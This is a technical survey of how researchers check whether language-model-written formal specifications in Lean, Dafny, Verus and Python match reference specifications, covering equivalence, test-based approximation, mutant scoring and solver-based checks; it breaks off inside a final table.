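# Testing whether a generated specification matches the intended one when equivalence cannot be proved

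## What it means for two specifications to agree, and what a finite test can show

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, what a program must do. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification on every input and having software check the proof. Engineers have mostly reserved it for compilers, operating-system kernels and other code where mistakes are expensive, because writing the specifications and proofs takes experts a long time. Large language models can now do some of this work. Given a description in English, a model can write a program, a specification for it and sometimes a proof that the program meets the specification.

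A valid proof can show that a program meets its specification, but no proof about the program can show that the specification matches what somebody wanted. For example, every program satisfies a specification that permits any output, so a verifier will accept any program against it. To measure how well a model writes specifications, researchers therefore compare the generated specification with a reference, usually written by people, that they treat as the correct statement of the intent. The reference can also be wrong, in which case they are comparing the generated specification with the wrong intent.

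### One small program

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, collected 189 programming tasks in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. One of them, removeElement, takes an array of integers and a position k and deletes the item at that position. Its specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the outputs that are correct for a given input. Under the precondition, k must be smaller than the size of the array, because Lean counts positions from zero. The postcondition has three clauses: the result is one item shorter than the array, the items before position k stay as they were, and every later item moves one place to the left.

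For the array [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, the only output that meets all three clauses is [1,2,4,5]. That pair of input and output is one of the task's positive tests, which a specification should accept. The task also has four negative tests, which a specification should reject. One uses an invalid input, k = 5, which is just past the end of the array. The other three combine the valid input k = 2 with outputs that each break exactly one clause: [1,2,4] is too short, [2,2,4,5] changes an item before the removed item, and [1,2,4,4] changes an item after it.

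### Two implications and the errors behind them

Write P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the generated ones. Following the definitions of Ye and colleagues, the two postconditions agree when both of these hold for every input x and every output y:

- P(x) and Q′(x, y) imply Q(x, y). If this fails, Q′ accepts some incorrect output and is too weak.
- P(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y). If this fails, Q′ rejects some correct output and is too strong.

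A postcondition can have both faults, even at a single input. One of the tasks asks for the smallest single-digit prime factor of a number, and the reference requires the answer 0 when the number is zero. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition that rejects 0 for that input and accepts 2, because every prime divides zero and the postcondition makes no exception for it.

Omitting a single clause can make a postcondition too weak. In a task about adding two numbers stored as lists of digits, o4-mini left out the ban on leading zeros, so its postcondition accepts [2,1,0] (012) where only [2,1] is right. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a postcondition for finding the maximum of an array. It requires only that the result be at least as large as every item, so it accepts 100 for [3,1,4,1,5]. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows much the same omission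 in a specification for finding a shortest list in a collection. The specification fixes the answer's length but doesn't require the answer to belong to the collection, so it accepts [9] for a collection of [1,2] and [3].

A postcondition that is too weak can let a faulty program through, and it can also block proofs about code that calls the method. Huang and colleagues point out that when a verifier checks a method call, it uses the method's specification and ignores its code. With the weak postcondition for the maximum, the verifier cannot prove in the calling program that the result is one of the array's items, even if the code always returns one. A postcondition that is too strong causes problems earlier, because correct programs fail verification against it.

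A precondition can also be too strong or too weak, but the effects are reversed. A precondition that is too strong excludes valid inputs. If a model wrote k < size − 1 for removeElement, callers could not delete the last item, and the valid input k = 4 on the five-item array would expose the fault. If it wrote k < size + 1, the precondition would be too weak and would allow k = 5. The effects are reversed because a stronger precondition reduces the inputs the program must handle, while a stronger postcondition reduces the outputs it may produce.

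Definitions of agreement also differ in how they treat invalid inputs. Ye and colleagues compare postconditions only on inputs that satisfy the reference precondition, a restriction expressed by P(x) in the two implications. Wang and colleagues omit P(x) and compare postconditions on all inputs. For example, a candidate for removeElement might match the reference on valid inputs and add that the array stays unchanged when k lies beyond its end. Its postcondition agrees with the reference under the first definition but not the second, because for k = 7 it accepts a result of five items, while the reference postcondition without its precondition requires four. Wang and colleagues knowingly accept conditions that are sufficient for equivalence and stricter than necessary, but a failure of one of these conditions points to a single clause rather than a mixture of two.

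### Why equivalence is hard to settle

Both implications range over all inputs and outputs. An array of integers has no maximum length and its items have no maximum size, so nobody can check removeElement by going through every case. A proof has to cover an arbitrary array, often by induction.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of specifications written in Lean or a comparable language either. Suppose the reference postcondition is "true", which accepts every output, and the candidate is "machine M, started on an empty tape, has not halted after y steps", where the output y is a natural number. These languages can express both conditions. It is easy to check any particular y by running M for y steps. But the two postconditions agree on every y exactly when M never halts, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can decide this for every machine. Many individual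 pairs are still easy to prove equivalent.

In practice, the first obstacle researchers meet is a proof search that finds no proof. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple probabilistic model, in which a language model writes proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. If a statement is true, the language model finds a proof with some probability p, which depends on the statement and the language model. If the statement is false, the probability is zero, because Rocq rejects every invalid proof. A proof that checks is therefore conclusive, but a failed search is not, because the statement could be false or could be true with a small p. The paper calls this result "Verification Undecidability", though the theorem concerns an inconclusive prover and not undecidability in Turing's sense. Proving equivalence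 makes p smaller still, because the proof must cover all cases, while a test covers only one.

Wang and colleagues used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to try to prove the implications between generated and reference specifications. Among the generated specifications that their own programs provably met and that had also passed a suite of input-output tests, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the remaining 36.8% are presumably wrong, but others may be equivalent even though Verus found no proof, and the percentage doesn't show which are which. Ye and colleagues designed their evaluator to handle such failed proofs. It tries a proof first, falls back on tests, and reports a relation that has only passed tests as one that "might hold".

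### What a passed test leaves open

A test checks whether two specifications agree on one case, rather than on all cases. For a valid input, a positive test can reveal only that a postcondition is too strong, and a negative test only that it is too weak. If the candidate misclassifies a correctly labelled test, this proves that the two specifications differ. A correct classification shows only that they agree on that case.

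A constructed candidate, not written by a model, shows how little this may amount to. Suppose the postcondition of removeElement requires the result to be one item shorter than the array and its sum to equal the old sum minus the removed item. For [1,2,3,4,5] and k = 2, the old sum is 15 and the removed item is 3, so the result must have four items that add up to 12.

| Output | Items | Sum | Sum-based candidate | Reference |
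|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,4,5] | 4 | 12 | accepts | accepts |
| [1,2,4] | 3 | 7 | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2,4,5] | 4 | 13 | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,4,4] | 4 | 11 | rejects | rejects |
| [5,4,2,1] | 4 | 12 | accepts | rejects |

The first four rows are the tests that Ye and colleagues print for this input, and the candidate passes all of them. In the last row, which is not one of their tests, the candidate accepts the right items in the wrong order. It would also accept [3,3,3,3] or [0,0,0,12], so it is much too weak. It is never too strong, because every output that the reference accepts has the right length and sum.

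Suppose the test cases are independent random draws from a population, and the candidate gives the wrong verdict on a share e of that population. One test misses the error with probability 1 − e, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks as n grows. For e = 1%, the chance that every test misses the error is about 95% with five tests and about 0.05% with 756. Both sizes are realistic, since the median task in the benchmark of Ye and colleagues has five positive tests, and Yang and colleagues use about 756 tests per problem.

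Solving the formula for e gives an upper bound on the error rate. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of e at which n straight passes would have a 5% chance, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 0.4% after 756 passes. After five passes it is 45%, so the candidate could still err on nearly half of all cases. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few passes and would give 60%.

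Postconditions that are too strong and those that are too weak need separate calculations. All 756 of those tests are positive, so they cannot expose a postcondition that is too weak. Yang and colleagues have ten negative tests per problem for that purpose, and ten random draws miss a 1% region about 90% of the time. Ye and colleagues have a median of twelve negative tests, some of which may test the precondition instead.

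### Why chosen tests do not earn these figures

Strictly, none of the percentages applies to either suite, because nobody drew the tests at random from a stated population. Ye and colleagues added positive tests, by hand and with language models, until the tests had run every line of the reference program. They made the negative tests by altering the positive ones, with at least three negative tests per positive test where the output type allowed it. Line coverage guarantees little about a specification, though it is a reasonable target for testing code. For example, the Lean program for removeElement is a single line, so any positive test covers all of it.

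Without a population, e has no definite value. For the sum-based candidate, with the same array and k = 2, the population could be the 625 arrays of four items with values from 1 to 5. Of these, 85 add up to 12, and one of the 85 is the correct answer, so the candidate accepts 84 of the 624 wrong outputs and e is about 13.5%. There is about a 65% chance that the candidate would reject all three of three randomly drawn wrong outputs, leaving its flaw undetected. If the values range from 1 to 100 instead, e drops below two in a million, although neither specification has changed.

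How people alter outputs can matter more than how many tests they run. Changing one item of [1,2,4,5] always changes the sum, and dropping or adding an item always changes the length. The three wrong outputs in the table from Verina's example are all of these kinds. The sum-based candidate would pass a thousand more tests like them, whereas a thousand random draws at e = 13.5% would almost certainly catch it. A single test that swaps two items, such as [2,1,4,5], is enough to catch it.

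Deliberately chosen inputs can also reveal faults with far fewer tests than random ones. The postcondition about prime factors is wrong only at input zero. Drawing inputs uniformly at random from 0 to 9,999 would take about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of including zero. The test suite from Ye and colleagues includes zero, with 0 as the correct output and 2 as an incorrect one, and those two tests reveal both faults.

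How much a passed test suite shows depends on how well its makers anticipated the likely mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) judge postconditions by running them on test inputs, and they explicitly assume that the tests are comprehensive enough to approximate all legal inputs. That may be reasonable for short textbook functions, but it has to be judged for each suite. For example, a suite won't reveal that a specification is missing a clause about order unless some test disturbs the order.

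### "Sound" and "complete" trade places

Results in this literature are hard to compare because papers define the same terms differently. Endres and colleagues call a postcondition test-set-correct when it holds for the reference program's output on every test input, and bug-complete when it catches each program in a set of faulty ones on at least one test. Similarly, in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) calls a postcondition correct, or sound, when it accepts every test pair, and defines completeness as the share of altered outputs it rejects. Ye and colleagues reverse these terms, using "complete" for accepting correct outputs and "sound" for rejecting wrong ones.

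| Work | Word for "not too strong" | Word for "not too weak" | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endres and colleagues | test-set-correct | bug-complete | reference program and faulty programs, on test inputs |
| Lahiri | correct, sound | complete | test pairs and altered outputs |
| Ye and colleagues | complete | sound | reference specification |
| Huang and colleagues | sound | complete | the program itself |
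| Wang and colleagues | complete | sound | reference specification |

The table describes postconditions. The two conventions differ because each group wants to rely on something different, and neither is a mistake. Ye and colleagues treat a specification as a filter for programs, so a sound one rejects every incorrect program. Huang and colleagues treat it as a description of an existing program, so a sound one is true of everything the program does, and a complete one rules out everything else. Because they judge a specification against the program rather than the intention behind it, a perfect description of a faulty program is both sound and complete in their sense, though it may be far from what anyone intended.

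"Sound" has a third use, describing verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one would prove every true claim. Lahiri uses "sound" for both specifications and verifiers. He notes that verifiers of this sort are sound but not necessarily complete, so a failed verification usually counts as an unknown outcome. His completeness scores are not directly comparable with the completeness rates of Ye and colleagues because they measure opposite errors. A postcondition that accepts everything scores zero on the first and passes the second.

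## nl2postcond in 2023: running postconditions on correct and faulty programs

Most Python and Java projects have no formal specification to serve as a reference, but many of their functions have an English comment describing what they should do. Endres and colleagues asked whether a language model could turn such a comment into an assertion, a line of ordinary code that is true or false for a given input and output. They called the task nl2postcond, for "natural language to postcondition". Because the assertion is code, they could judge it by running it on the outputs of programs they knew to be right or wrong, without a proof.

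### Two scores from one reference program

Each problem consists of an English description, a correct reference program r, and a set T of test inputs. Running r on these inputs produces the expected outputs, so T doesn't need to include them. The prompt contains the description and sometimes the code of r, but never the tests. The language model generates one assertion about the function's input and return value.

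The first score, test-set correctness, stands in for correctness on every legal input. Write post(i, o) for the value of the assertion on input i and output o. The assertion is test-set-correct when

post(i, r(i)) = true for every i in T.

If an assertion fails this check and r is correct, the assertion is too strong. An assertion that passes may still be useless, since the constant "true" passes on any test set.

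A second score is needed to expose assertions that are too weak. Ideally it would compare the assertion with the strongest postcondition of r, which permits exactly the outputs that r produces, but computing that postcondition is intractable. Endres and colleagues instead collect a set M of faulty programs, or mutants, each of which differs from r on at least one test. The bug-completeness score is the share of these programs that the assertion catches:

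score(post) = |{c in M : post(i, c(i)) = false for at least one i in T}| / |M|

An assertion that scores 1 is bug-complete, and the constant "true" scores 0. Only test-set-correct assertions are scored, because the constant "false" would otherwise catch every faulty program. A test-set-correct assertion holds for r(i) on every test, so it can fail for c(i) only where the two outputs differ, which means it catches a faulty program only by rejecting a wrong output.

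### A score worked by hand

One of the problems asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. The programmer wants to delete every number that occurs more than once, so [1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4]. The description could also mean that one copy of each number should stay. GPT-4 wrote an assertion for each reading:

- `len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))` requires the input and the result to contain equally many different numbers.
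- `all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)` requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input.

Endres and colleagues say that the programmer can recognise the `count` assertion as the one that matches the intent. We can score it using three test inputs and four faulty programs, all invented for this example.

| Program | Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | Output for [3,1,2] | Output for [5,5] | `count` assertion |
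|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | [1,3,4] | [3,1,2] | [] | always holds |
| Keeps one copy of each number | [1,2,3,4] | [3,1,2] | [5] | fails on two tests |
| Sorts the correct result | [1,3,4] | [1,2,3] | [] | always holds |
| Always returns an empty list | [] | [] | [] | always holds |
| Returns only the repeated numbers | [2] | [] | [5] | fails on two tests |

The `len` assertion is not test-set-correct because it fails on [1,2,3,2,4], where the input has four distinct numbers and the reference output has three. It would have passed if [3,1,2] had been the only test.

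The `count` assertion holds for every reference output and catches two of the four faulty programs, so its score is 0.5. It matches the intended reading of the description but is much too weak. It accepts an empty list for any input, because an empty list contains no number to break the rule.

If the assertion also required every number that occurs once in the input to appear in the result, it would catch the program that always returns an empty list, and its score would rise to 0.75. It would miss only the sorting program, because neither clause constrains order. The assertion `return_list == [n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1]` catches all four programs, but it reimplements the function.

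An assertion gets full credit for a faulty program if it rejects at least one of the program's wrong outputs, even if it accepts others. For example, the program that returns only the repeated numbers gives an empty list for [3,1,2]. The `count` assertion accepts this wrong output but still gets full credit because it rejects the program's output on another test. The score also depends on which faulty programs are in the set. Without the sorting program and the empty-list program, the same assertion would score 1.

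### Where the faulty programs come from

Software testing researchers usually create mutants by making small edits to a correct program, such as replacing one operator with another. Endres and colleagues gave two reasons for not doing this. Real mistakes can differ from the correct program much more than a mutant with one or two changed operators does. And a person who writes a subtly wrong program may use a different kind of loop or library function, which swapping operators won't produce.

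They therefore asked GPT-3.5 for 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed at least one test. They called these natural mutants, because the model had been trying to solve the problem. Some problems yielded very few, so they requested another 200 programs and told the model to include an error. After removing duplicates, they had between 4 and 233 faulty programs per problem, with a median of 55. For the problem with only four, missing one program lowers an assertion's score by 25 percentage points.

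Removing duplicates prevents one common mistake from dominating the score. In the formal definition, two mutants are distinct if their outputs differ on at least one test. The experiment used a stricter rule, under which no two mutants may fail the same set of tests. In the example above, a program that sorts the correct result in descending order would return [4,3,1], [3,2,1] and []. It fails on the same two inputs as the program that always returns an empty list, so only one could stay. The two-clause assertion catches the empty-list program but misses the descending one, so its score would depend on which one stayed. Such coincidences are less likely with hundreds of tests, but all programs that fail every test still count as one.

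The 2023 study did not compare sampled programs with operator swaps. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) made a related comparison on 420 Python and Java methods from open-source projects. It used two kinds of mutants, some made with standard mutation operators and others made by having GPT-4o mini rewrite one line of the method. It then tested whether postconditions that caught every mutant of one kind also caught every mutant of the other. When GPT-5 had seen both the code and the comment of a Python method, 15.5% of its postconditions that caught all the operator mutants missed at least one model-written mutant, and 15.4% of those that caught all the model-written mutants missed at least one operator mutant. For Java, the figures were 14.6% and 4.9%.

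Operator swaps thus expose some gaps that model-written mutants miss, and a benchmark is better with both. This weakens the case for leaving operator swaps out, but it doesn't settle the original question, because GPT-4o mini changed only one line at a time, whereas Endres and colleagues wanted whole programs that might differ greatly from the reference.

### Results on 164 short Python problems

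For their main study, Endres and colleagues used EvalPlus, a version of the HumanEval programming benchmark with many more tests. It has 164 short Python problems with about 775 tests each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, each wrote ten assertions per problem for each of four prompts, for a total of 19,680. The "base" prompt asked for a postcondition, and the "simple" prompt asked for one that captures only an aspect of the function. Each prompt had a version with the reference program and one without it.

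These are the 2023 results for prompts that contained only the description. The mean scores cover only assertions that had passed the correctness check.

| Model and prompt | Test-set-correct assertions | Problems with a correct assertion among ten | Mean score, natural mutants | Mean score, all mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple | 77% | 158 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, base | 63% | 144 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
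| GPT-3.5, simple | 55% | 143 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, base | 46% | 143 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| StarChat, simple | 25% | 139 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| StarChat, base | 21% | 134 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The best correctness result was GPT-4's 77% with the simple prompt. The 158 problems correspond to 96% at accept@10, a measure modelled on pass@k. If c of m sampled assertions are correct, accept@k is the chance that a random choice of k includes a correct one, which is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k and m both ten, a problem counts as solved if any of its ten assertions is correct. This is generous to StarChat, which solved 139 problems even though about three in four of its assertions were wrong. A user without a reference program would not know which of the ten assertions to keep.

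GPT-4's simple assertions were correct more often than its base assertions but caught far fewer faulty programs. For example, one problem asks for a function that replaces spaces with underscores, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a hyphen. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 required only that the result contain no spaces. This is correct, but it would also accept a program that deletes all the text. With the base prompt, GPT-4 tried to specify everything and wrongly banned two underscores in a row, even though two consecutive spaces should become two underscores.

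Which prompt is better depends on how much harm a wrong assertion does. If a wrong assertion counts as zero, multiplying the correctness rate by the mean score gives GPT-4 0.54 with the base prompt and 0.40 with the simple one. These are rough estimates, because the study averaged the scores by problem. But a wrong assertion can be worse than none, since it raises false alarms about correct code, and then the simple prompt looks better. Showing the model the reference program made no significant difference to correctness but raised the mean score by about 5%, apparently because the model more often reimplemented the function as an assertion.

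Endres and colleagues also labelled 900 of GPT-4's simple assertions by hand. Almost half checked the result's type, for example that it is an integer. These assertions caught only 27% of the faulty programs on average, even though some of them contained other checks. Assertions that required part of the result to equal a computed value caught 89%, but only 17.5% of the assertions did this. The kind of check was not significantly related to whether an assertion was correct, so discarding assertions that fail the tests does little to remove those that catch few faulty programs.

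For all twelve combinations of model and prompt, the mean score was lower on natural mutants alone than on the full set. The full set also contains the natural mutants, so the gap between natural and deliberately seeded errors is probably wider than the gap in the table. A model told to make a mistake may choose a cruder one than it would make in a real attempt at the problem. Endres and colleagues warn that seeded errors may inflate the score, but kept them because natural ones are expensive to collect.

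More recent models still have trouble with longer code. Zhang and Zhai tested models on methods averaging about 30 lines and required each set of postconditions to catch every mutant. With one attempt per method, 48% of GPT-5's sets passed the tests and 26% also caught every mutant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests more often (63%) but caught every mutant less often (21%), much as the simple prompt did in 2023. Of the 50 missed mutants they examined, 78% were missed because of weak conditions on the return value, such as a check of its type or of a special case. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the code is harder and the models had to write in dedicated specification languages. Misuse of those languages explained 54% of the incorrect postconditions they examined.

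### How many tests are enough

Endres and colleagues also used the hand-labelled sample to measure how often an assertion passed every test but was wrong on some other input. This happened for 1.1% of the 900 assertions, or about ten, all for one problem whose tests did not cover negative inputs properly. They calculated that with the original HumanEval tests, which are far fewer, 7% of GPT-4's results at accept@10 would have been false positives. They concluded that test-set correctness is a reasonable approximation on EvalPlus and less so on HumanEval.

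The larger suite includes the smaller one, so it rejects at least as many assertions. The 1.1% is a share of individual assertions, while the 7% is based on accept@10, where one wrong assertion that passes the tests is enough to make a problem look solved. The true difference between the suites may therefore be smaller than the figures suggest. The labelled assertions also all came from the simple prompt. Base assertions contain more conditions that could be wrong on an untested input, so the 1.1% may be too low for them.

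These errors become common when there are only a few tests. *DeCon* (2025), which uses generated postconditions to detect incorrect test assertions, compared HumanEval's tests with the few input-output examples in the problem descriptions. GPT-3.5 generated 1,698 different assertions, and HumanEval's tests rejected 671 of them. The examples alone rejected 539 of those 671 and missed 132. Filtering with only the examples would therefore have kept about 1,160 assertions, at least 11% of them wrong. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 17%. Both figures are probably too low because HumanEval's tests also miss some errors.

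Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built the EvalPlus test suite by having a language model propose inputs and then altering them automatically. They also made a version 47 times smaller, with roughly 16 selected tests per problem, that was about as effective at catching faulty programs. However, a test that catches no additional faulty program might still be the one that exposes a faulty postcondition.

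Using too few mutants similarly inflates the bug-completeness score. When Zhang and Zhai kept a random tenth of their mutants (two or three per method), GPT-5's postconditions appeared complete 33% of the time. The figure was 26.2% with 80% of the mutants and 25.5% with all of them. This levelling off suggests that adding more mutants of the same kinds would barely change the score, but the result may not hold for mistakes that neither of their ways of generating mutants produces.

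Both scores also become harder to interpret once a model can use them as feedback. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reused the EvalPlus tests and the 2023 mutants with Llama 4 Scout, which was given the reference program. With a single prompt, 73.3% of its postconditions were correct and they caught 36.0% of the mutants on average. With up to twelve attempts, and feedback on whether each one passed the tests and caught the mutants, the figures rose to 99.4% and 89.6%. Independent sampling with the same limit reached only 84.9% and 52.6%, so the feedback helped. But the method is designed to maximise the same two scores used to evaluate it, and some of the gain may be specific to these tests and mutants. The advantage over repeated sampling was smaller on 384 faulty programs from programming contests, where SpecMind caught 39.6% of the bugs with ten attempts and repeated sampling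 caught 27.9%. Those bugs may be harder to catch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original gain was overfitting.

### Historical bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of 835 historical bugs from 17 Java projects, to test whether generated assertions could catch mistakes in real software. For each bug, Defects4J includes the faulty code, the fixed code, at least one "trigger" test that reproduces the bug, and a set of regression tests. They could use 525 of the bugs, which involved changes to 840 methods. GPT-4 and StarChat wrote ten assertions per method from the comments in the source file, once with the faulty code in the prompt and once without it. Both models also received some surrounding code, because their assertions rarely compiled without it.

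An assertion caught a bug if it passed all the tests on the fixed method and failed at least one on the faulty method. Across both models and both prompts, the assertions caught 64 of the 525 bugs (12.2%). The best combination, GPT-4 with the faulty code in its prompt, caught 47. Only 39% of the assertions from that combination were test-set-correct, well below the EvalPlus results, partly because 27% did not compile.

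One of the bugs was in a method that wraps text. The method's comment says that each line should have at most a given number of characters, but the method sometimes produced longer lines. Given the comment but not the code, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line exceeds this limit. The assertion catches the bug and points to its cause.

Each bug came with a test already known to trigger it, so the assertion only had to fail on the wrong result. The experiment therefore does not show that the assertions would have found these bugs unaided. In practice, somebody would still have to run the code on such an input and choose among the assertions without a corrected version of the code to check them against.

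The same advantage affects the comparison with TOGA, an earlier system that predicts the expected result of a particular test. TOGA caught 42 of the usable bugs, only five of which were among the 64. It could not have caught 52 of the 64 because its automatic test generator never reached the faulty code. The generated assertions ran on the trigger tests, which do reach it. However, TOGA found many bugs in which a program wrongly throws an exception or fails to throw one, and nl2postcond does not cover those.

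An assertion can meet the bug-catching criterion and still be wrong, as happened with a third tool, Daikon, which infers postconditions from patterns in the results of program runs. For one mathematical method it inferred that the result is always close to 1.00002 or 1.5, the values that came up in the regression tests. This held on all the tests of the fixed method and failed on the faulty one, so it counted as catching the bug. But the fixed method can return many other positive numbers. GPT-4's assertion for this method required only that the result be at least zero, which is true in general and also caught the bug. Two of the three Daikon postconditions that met the criterion were overfitted to the tests. Endres and colleagues believe that most of the language models' bug-catching assertions are valid beyond the tests, but they base this on their own reading of the code.

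### One right output and code that runs

Both scores rely on the reference program being deterministic and its output being the only correct one, but many tasks allow several correct outputs. Suppose a function should return a shortest list from a collection, the collection is [1,2], [3] and [4], and the reference returns [3] because it comes first. An assertion that requires the first shortest list passes the correctness check, although it wrongly rejects [4]. A program that returns the last shortest list is correct, but it would be counted as faulty because its output differs from the reference. An assertion that rightly accepts either answer would then score lower for failing to reject that program's output. On such a task, both scores favour assertions that are too strong.

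The scores also don't cover preconditions, since every test input is assumed to be legal. The assertion must be something a computer can evaluate without changing the program's data. The `count` assertion qualifies because it loops over a finite list, but a check over every integer would never finish. Languages designed for formal verification do allow such conditions.

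## Specifications that cannot be run: solver-checked cases in 2024, full equivalence proofs in 2025

Dafny, a language designed for verification, allows postconditions that nl2postcond's method cannot evaluate, because a computer cannot run them. For example, a postcondition for the greatest common divisor of two positive integers might require the result to divide both inputs and to be at least as large as every integer that divides both. The last clause cannot be run because it covers all integers. A programmer could replace it with a finite loop, since numbers larger than the inputs don't matter, but the test would then check the programmer's version instead of the generated one.

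Some definitions cannot be run. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) mentions ghost variables, which exist only for the proof. The compiler deletes them, so they have no value while the program runs. In Lean, a specification can also define a relation by rules alone. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines the Fibonacci numbers with three rules: position 0 holds 0, position 1 holds 1, and if positions n and n + 1 hold a and b, then position n + 2 holds a + b. These rules determine every Fibonacci number, but they don't give Lean a function to call. Showing that position 3 holds 2 requires a small proof from the rules.

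When a specification cannot be run, checking it against even one test case requires a proof. Some researchers prove test cases one at a time, while others reason that since a proof is needed anyway, it should cover every case.

### Turning a test into a proof

In his 2024 paper, Lahiri proposed testing Dafny specifications symbolically. Dafny normally checks a method's code against its postcondition. Lahiri keeps the postcondition but replaces the code with the expected output of a test. If Dafny verifies the new method, the postcondition accepts that output.

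His main example is a method that finds the elements two arrays share. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition with two clauses: every item in the result occurs in both arrays, and no item occurs in the result twice. One test uses the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] and expects [4,5]. The check has four steps:

1. A script copies the method's header and postcondition and leaves out the code.
2. In place of the code, the script tells Dafny to assume that the inputs are the two arrays from the test, and it sets the result to [4,5].
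3. Dafny translates the claim that this result satisfies the postcondition into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Here the solver finds a proof, so the postcondition accepts the correct output.
4. The script changes the result to a wrong one, such as [6], and runs Dafny again. This time the proof should fail.

The paper writes the task in step 3 as the Hoare triple {true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}. This means that if the condition on the left holds before the program in the middle runs, the condition on the right holds afterwards. The program only assigns the test's input i to x and its output o to y, and φ is the postcondition. The triple must hold for every test, and the completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which it does not hold.

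GPT-4's postcondition rejects [6], because 6 is only in the first array, but it accepts [4] and [5], and scores 0.6. It requires every item in the result to be shared but doesn't require the result to include every shared item, so even an empty list satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first clause fixes this.

This method needs neither a reference program nor a collection of faulty ones, so it takes much less work to set up than the one in the 2023 study. Its alterations are cruder, though. The script makes at most five per test, by flipping a Boolean, shifting an integer by up to 10, changing or adding a character in a string, or dropping or inserting an item in an array. Because it never reorders an array, a sorting postcondition that required only that the output contain the same items as the input would get a perfect score, although it accepts unsorted results.

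### Comparison with human labels

Lahiri tried the script on 153 short Dafny problems, each with three tests, that Misu and colleagues had adapted from a Python benchmark. GPT-4 had written most of the specifications, and Misu and colleagues had labelled them by hand as wrong, weak or strong. The script could check 64 of the specifications.

With a few exceptions, specifications labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One weak specification, for a method that counts certain substrings, required only that the count not be negative.

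In at least three of the exceptions, the label was wrong. Misu and colleagues had labelled as strong both the postcondition for shared elements and one for the largest difference between two items of a list. The second requires the result to be at least as large as every difference but doesn't require it to equal any of them. Three other specifications labelled strong failed the correctness check because somebody had miscopied the tests, one of which gave 25 as the cube of 5. A disagreement between a specification and a test doesn't show which is wrong, but in these cases it led Lahiri to errors that the human reviewers had missed.

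The evidence is still preliminary. Lahiri appears to have chosen the 0.66 threshold after seeing the scores, so it needs to be tested on new data. Many of the 89 unchecked specifications were left out because the script could not parse them, a failure unrelated to the method. Others were left out because Dafny could not prove that a correct specification accepts a correct output. Those tend to contain recursion or awkward quantifiers, and such specifications were the reason for using a solver.

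### When the solver gives up

Dafny may fail to prove a true statement about a concrete value even when it can prove the general one. For example, a specification might count the true values in an array with a recursive function that looks at one item and calls itself on the rest. Dafny unfolds such a function only a limited number of times, which is enough for a proof by induction, but a test with a long array needs as many unfoldings as the array has items. Similarly, to show that 97 is prime, the solver has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96. Hints can help, and Lahiri's script already adds some that list the arrays item by item.

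A failed proof is inconclusive on a correct output, but the script counts the same kind of failure on an altered output as a rejection, which improves the specification's score. Lahiri defends this by noting that the script tries altered outputs only after Dafny has proved the specification correct on all the tests. The two proof tasks differ in a single value, so he conjectures that the solver would usually have found the second proof if one existed.

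This is plausible for the shared elements, but changing a value can also make a proof harder. For example, a method should return a prime factor of its input, but its postcondition requires only a prime. For the input 6 and the output 2, the proof is trivial. If the script changes the 2 to 11, the output still satisfies the postcondition, but the solver must rule out the divisors from 2 to 10 to prove it. If the solver fails, the script records a rejection, and the weak postcondition scores better than it should. An incomplete solver can therefore make weak specifications look tighter than they are, in addition to making good ones look too strong.

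### Test assertions that Dafny checks without running anything

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, check whether the postcondition implies the expected output, rather than whether it accepts it. Their tests call a method and assert what it returns. Dafny checks these assertions at compile time and reasons about the called method using only its precondition and postcondition. An assertion can therefore be verified only if the specification rules out every other answer for that input. Testing the specification against altered outputs could not establish this for even one input, however many were tried.

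Lahiri considered and rejected this form of check in 2024. The check gives only a pass or a fail, and it wrongly fails a specification when several outputs are correct. Faria and colleagues avoid the second problem by listing the correct outputs in the assertion.

One of their examples is a method that searches an array for a value and returns a position where the value occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions with some or all of these clauses:

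- A: if the result is −1, the value is not in the array.
- B: if the result is 0 or more, it is a position in the array and the value is there.
- C: the result is at least −1 and less than the array's length.
- D: the value does not occur at any earlier position.

Searching [3,2,1,3] for 3 may correctly return 0 or 3, because the description doesn't require the first position. Dafny should therefore fail to prove the statement in the last column of the table.

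| Postcondition | Results it permits | "Result is 0 or 3" | "Result is 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
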